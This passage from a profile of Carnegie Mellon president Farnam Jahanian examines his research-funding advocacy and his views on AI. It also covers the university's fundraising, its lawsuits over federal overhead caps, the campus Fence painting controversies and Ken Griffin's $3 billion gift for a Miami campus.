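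A different objection is that the system needs reform more than it needs money. An essay from Lux Capital, an investment firm, said that, opportunistically speaking, the Trump administration's planned science cuts were a blessing. Jahanian also wants changes in how the government funds research, and he told Congress in 2021 that the country could not "merely spend our way" to competitiveness. But he wants more money as well, and he doesn't seem to have answered the claim that cuts would help bring about reform.

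He also has a stake in the outcome, since Carnegie Mellon receives more than $600 million a year in outside research funding. His argument may still be right, but most university presidents would make it regardless of the evidence.

By June 2026 he was defending existing funding. In an interview with Rachel Nuwer for *Scientific American*, he warned that federal research money faced "serious cuts" just when the country's competitiveness depended on it most. He didn't name programs or amounts. He again called for large, sustained investment in AI, advanced manufacturing and quantum computing, and he repeated word for word a sentence from his 2021 testimony that praised early federal investment.

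He now put more emphasis on speed. He wanted to "dramatically shorten the distance between discovery and impact", and said universities had to rebuild public trust by showing their value. The goal of speed is in some tension with his 2021 point that discoveries often take a long and unpredictable time to become useful. He would probably answer that AI can shorten that time.

### His views on AI

Jahanian talks about AI mainly as a tool for research. In the 2026 interview, he called its rise "as a foundational tool for discovery and innovation" one of the most significant intellectual developments of our time. He expects it to speed up the whole process from idea to practical use.

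He has said much less about AI's risks. In his 2021 testimony, he acknowledged in one clause that AI raises ethical, policy and privacy questions, and he recommended making ethics, privacy and effects on workers part of science education and research at every level. In 2013 he warned that people could use large linked datasets to identify individuals, and he proposed research into analysis methods with built-in privacy protection. In both cases he treated the problem as one for researchers and did not propose new rules.

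He was more specific about jobs, telling the committee in 2021 that technology was already outpacing people at some tasks and that whole industries would grow or shrink as a result. Citing an American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, he said that up to 11 million workers might need retraining within three years. He recommended lifelong education, apprenticeships, and more teaching of skills such as communication, problem-solving and ethical thinking, which he expected to become more valuable as automation advanced. He didn't discuss what should happen to people whom retraining doesn't help.

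Jahanian didn't take a position on AI regulation, or on whether advanced AI could escape human control, in either the testimony or the 2026 interview. He came closest in 2011, when he praised the Obama administration's proposed cybersecurity law as a "measured approach" that relied on private innovation. He was speaking as a government official about the government's own bill, so his praise is weak evidence of his views on regulating AI.

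## How did he come to lead Carnegie Mellon, and what has he done as president?

Jahanian joined Carnegie Mellon as vice president for research in September 2014 and became its president three and a half years later. The university describes the first job vaguely, as "nurturing excellence in research, scholarship and creative activities". At most universities, that officer oversees the grants office and research rules, and deals with outside funders. Jahanian was provost from May 2015 to June 2017 and had a large part in the university's long-range planning.

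Subra Suresh stepped down as president in mid-2017, and Jahanian became interim president that July. The trustees made the appointment permanent on March 8, 2018, after an international search. By then he had run the university for eight months, so the trustees had seen him do the job. The university had about 14,500 students at the time, according to Butler Eagle's *CMU names Farnam Jahanian president*. In February 2023 the trustees gave him a second five-year term, which should end in 2028.

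### Money, buildings and student aid

Most of the headline figures for his presidency come from Carnegie Mellon, and several have no baseline. The university credits him with expanding its research, which now draws more than $600 million a year in outside funding. Without the 2017 figure, that total doesn't show how much the funding grew under him.

The fundraising campaign is easier to judge because it had a target. In October 2018 the university set out to raise $2 billion by 2024. By April 2024 nearly 67,000 people had given $2.3 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon. The campaign closed in November 2025 with more than $2.5 billion from over 72,000 donors. It clearly succeeded, though deans and fundraising staff do much of the work in any campaign, and rising share prices in those years increased the wealth of rich donors.

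The university also expects to have spent nearly $1 billion on buildings and other infrastructure by 2027. The Robotics Innovation Center opened in Pittsburgh's Hazelwood Green district on February 27, 2026. A new science building, which will house biology, chemistry and the Neuroscience Institute, was still under construction in 2026. In May 2021 the Richard King Mellon Foundation gave $75 million toward the building's expected cost of $210 million (Carnegie Mellon University).

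Carnegie Mellon meets the full "demonstrated need" of undergraduates who are US citizens or permanent residents. This policy excludes international students. Need is calculated with a formula, whose estimate of what a family can afford may differ from the family's own. The university says it has greatly increased its spending on undergraduate aid under Jahanian, but its biography of him gives no amount. In 2018, one couple gave the university $50 million, the largest gift for scholarships it had received. Newer programs include the Rales Fellows program for graduate students in science and engineering.

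In September 2026 the university rose six places in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, to 14th, its highest position ever. A university's rank depends on the ranking's formula and its rivals' performance as well as its president's work.

### Who started the AI programs?

Carnegie Mellon had been a center of AI research for decades before Jahanian arrived, so he has mostly backed and funded work that other people started. For example, the School of Computer Science began its undergraduate major in AI in 2018, the year he became president. He held the university's top academic and executive posts while the major was taking shape, but most of the credit should go to the professors, since they design and teach new degrees.

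The Army also made its own decision to put the headquarters of its AI task force at Carnegie Mellon. The university helped launch the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Institute in Pittsburgh, but the institute is independent and has more than $250 million in public and private funding. Jahanian helped make Carnegie Mellon an attractive partner for both. It is hard to say how much difference he made, because the university's robotics researchers would have been a strong attraction under any president.

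His own initiatives are mostly organizational. According to Carnegie Mellon's archive of his campus messages, he has set up advisory boards, including one on start-ups and work with industry in 2023 and one on student mental health in 2025. In January 2026, the university and the Gates Foundation launched Learnvia, a national nonprofit meant to improve student success and job training. The results of these initiatives will take years to measure.

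### Suing the government and hosting the president

In February 2025 Carnegie Mellon joined a lawsuit by the Association of American Universities, which represents large research universities, against the federal government over a cap on overhead payments. These payments are a percentage that agencies add to a research project's direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, to cover shared costs such as laboratories, electricity and accounting. In May the university joined another of the association's lawsuits, against a 15% cap that the NSF had announced for all new grants.

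The cap matters because universities usually negotiate much higher rates. On a project with $1 million in direct costs, a university with a 50% rate would receive $500,000 for overhead. Under the cap it would receive $150,000 and have to find the rest elsewhere or do less research. In the May lawsuit, Jahanian's university was suing over a policy of the agency where he had once run a directorate.

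He updated employees on the university's finances in August 2025, held budget town halls that September, and wrote again in May 2026 about the next steps. In June 2026 he changed the rules on remote work for staff, arguing that staff and students benefit from working in the same place.

The university kept working closely with the federal government while suing it. In June 2025 the Defense Department renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the Software Engineering Institute for another five years. On July 15 the university hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at the request of Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican. President Trump attended, and a dispute over a painted fence became the best-documented controversy of Jahanian's presidency.

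### The Fence

Students have painted messages on the Fence, in the center of the Pittsburgh campus, since at least 1946. By custom only students may paint it, by hand and at night, and a group protects its message by guarding the Fence in person. Before the summit, protesters painted "No Trump" and "Protest the Summit", and the administration left both alone. It also asked the Secret Service to keep the Fence outside the security perimeter so that people could still reach it.

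The night before the summit, the College Democrats painted "No Rapists On Our Campus" on one side of the Fence and "Shame On You" on the other. They were referring to a 2023 civil trial that found Trump liable for sexual abuse and defamation. Trotter described what followed in *Fence fight*, a 2025 report for the Pittsburgh news site TribLive. The students left the Fence unguarded because they had heard, through an intermediary with the Secret Service, that nobody would disturb it. At 8 a.m. one of them found it painted black. They restored the message at 11, and two Secret Service agents came to speak to them. The dean of students, Gina Casalegno, then told them that Jahanian had decided to paint it over. Shortly before noon, university staff covered the message again.

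Avalon Sueiro, president of the College Democrats, told Trotter that the university had silenced them and was "quietly folding to the pressure". Jahanian gave his reasons the next day in Carnegie Mellon's *A Message About the Fence and Discourse at CMU* (2025). He said the painted message had crossed a line because of its "personal, unaccountable nature", not its viewpoint. He also worried that, with national attention on the campus, people would mistake it for the university's opinion. He stopped all new painting until the following week.

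These reasons aren't fully convincing. The message may have been anonymous at 8 a.m., but its painters were talking to the dean before staff removed it the second time. The university had also allowed "No Trump," which people could have mistaken for its opinion too. His objection that the message was a personal attack on a visitor was stronger. But by his own account, the university had told students only to avoid obscenity and incitement to violence, so they had no way of knowing that personal attacks weren't allowed.

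Sara Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania told Trotter that the removal was ironic but did not violate the First Amendment, because Carnegie Mellon is a private institution. In a precedent of sorts, painters had removed a derogatory line about the French president, François Mitterrand, on the day he visited, according to a 1988 article in the university's magazine.

Student groups with different political views criticized the closure. On the night of July 20, students built a substitute fence outside the building where Jahanian has his office, with messages that included "Black Lives Matter" and "Republican is not a bad word". He reopened the real fence the next day with no new rules. In Carnegie Mellon's *Next Steps for The Fence and Campus Dialogue* (2025), he apologized for not acknowledging the pain of sexual assault in his first letter, but not for removing the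 message. Anthony Cacciato, president of the College Republicans, said he was "cautiously optimistic" (Trotter, 2025, *Carnegie Mellon president reopens The Fence*).

### New rules for painted messages

In September 2025 Jahanian set up a working group of students, faculty, staff and alumni, which delivered Carnegie Mellon's *Final Report of the Fence Working Group* (2026) the following June. The group confirmed that the university has the legal right to control the Fence. The trustees have ultimate authority over the campus and leave its daily running to the president. But nobody had written down how the administration and student government should share decisions, so each side could believe it had the final word.

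The group also explained that the Fence differs from a newspaper or a notice board because it holds one message at a time and only about 100 go up in a year, so whoever paints it keeps everyone else off. This is a reasonable argument for rules on turn-taking, but a less convincing one for controlling what people say on their turn.

The group mainly recommended restraint by both students and the administration. It said students should avoid, among other things, attacks on private individuals and on ethnic or religious groups. The administration should paint over messages only in rare, extreme cases where they create a serious risk for the university, not to enforce good manners or spare people discomfort. The group called the risk of lawsuits over anonymous messages a gray area. Its call for restraint carries more weight because Jahanian had appointed the group himself. His 2025 decision does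 not fit that standard well, because he cited civility and the university's image and did not mention legal risk.

Weeks later, in late June 2026, someone painted a message in Yiddish that experts translated as "death to Zionism". Staff removed it after consulting campus police, and Jahanian defended them in Carnegie Mellon's *An Update on the University's Response to Threatening Language* (2026). He said a call for death broke a longstanding policy against threats of violence. He also said the university was not responding to a message on the other side, which criticized Zionism and called for a free Palestine.

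The phrase appeared again on July 3. Student government asked the administration to keep its response narrow, and Jahanian had staff paint over only the word "Zionism" (Carnegie Mellon's *Standing Firm Against Threats And Upholding Our Community Standards*, 2026). He said the issue was community standards, not free expression.

It was plainly both. Zionism is a political movement, and people can want it to end without wanting to hurt anyone. But "death to" is violent language, the message was anonymous, and Jewish students and staff had told the university that it frightened them, so the case for removal was much stronger than in 2025. He had also learned something about procedure, since this time the administration spoke to student leaders first and covered only one word.

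In September 2026 the university issued interim rules with three levels of oversight. According to *CMU admin could repaint Fence in emergency under new guidelines* (Franklin, 2026), administrators can now repaint the Fence without consulting students if they judge that a message creates an emergency risk of physical harm. The message about Trump would probably not have met that test. Students have lost some of their traditional control, but they now have a written standard they can hold the president to.

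### The Griffin gift and the Miami campus

On September 30, 2026, Carnegie Mellon announced a $3 billion gift from Ken Griffin, the founder and chief executive of the investment firm Citadel. The university calls it the largest gift by an individual in the history of higher education. The next largest single gift listed in *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon* (Hollingsworth, 2026) is $2 billion to Oregon Health & Science University in 2025. Griffin's gift is also larger than the total from Carnegie Mellon's seven-year campaign.

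| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $500 million | School of Computer Science, now the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science |
| $500 million | Other priorities at the Pittsburgh campus |
| $2 billion | Carnegie Mellon University Miami, a new campus |

The Miami campus will cover 35 acres in Wynwood, an arts district north of downtown that has attracted technology companies. The university plans for 3,375 undergraduate, master's and doctoral students at full size, which news reports round up to about 3,500. It also plans for nearly 300 faculty, or one for every 11 or 12 students (Lake, 2026, *Ken Griffin doubles down on Miami with a record $3 billion gift*).

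The gift comes to about $590,000 per student place, but a campus needs money every year after it opens. If construction took half of the $2 billion and the university invested the rest, spending 4.5% of it a year would provide $45 million annually. That is about $150,000 for each faculty member, before paying for other staff, laboratories or student aid. The campus would still depend on tuition, research grants and further gifts.

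Its academic plan is unusual. Instead of majors, the university intends to organize teaching and research around four "grand challenge" areas:

- human health and biological discovery
- national security and strategic capabilities
- energy and climate resilience
- advanced manufacturing and industrial transformation

The attraction is that real problems span several departments. Making a power grid more reliable, for example, takes engineers, computer scientists and economists. The risk is that students learn a little of each subject but not enough of any to be useful. Employers and graduate schools also know what a computer science degree means, but the new campus will have to explain its own degrees to them. Jahanian argues that AI "demands that we rethink how we educate students", but that could equally justify changing the existing majors in Pittsburgh.

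Griffin's interests best explain the choice of Miami. He moved Citadel's headquarters there in 2022 and is building a 54-story tower in the city, so having well-trained graduates nearby would be useful to him. He will also join Carnegie Mellon's board of trustees, as large donors to universities often do. The board appoints the president and will have to judge whether the Miami project is going well. Other trustees may find it awkward to vote to delay or shrink the campus in front of the man paying for it.

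Pittsburgh gets a third of the money, which is still a very large sum. In June 2026, after talks with city officials, Jahanian had promised $3 million over five years for projects to help the city's residents. That is $600,000 a year, or about a thousandth of the university's outside research funding. The comparison with $2 billion for Miami is unflattering but a little unfair, because donors usually decide how their gifts are used.

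In October the university chose Jignesh Patel, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, as dean and vice president of the Miami campus (Dahlberg, 2026, *Carnegie Mellon names dean and VP of Miami campus. Let's meet him*). On November 11 Jahanian announced the members of four faculty working groups, one for each challenge area, that will help set the campus's research agenda. Faculty can therefore influence what happens within the four areas, but the university had already announced the areas before it named the groups.

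Construction is due to start in 2027. Carnegie Mellon's biography of Jahanian gives no opening date, and Carnegie Mellon (2026) described the plans as "subject to necessary regulatory approvals" without listing them. A university opening a campus in another state normally needs a state license, its accreditor's consent and local planning permission. State politics should not be much of an obstacle, since Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, spoke about the campus in Wynwood the day after the announcement. The schedule may be a bigger problem for Jahanian, because if his second term ends in 2028 and he doesn't serve a third, his successor will probably open the campus.
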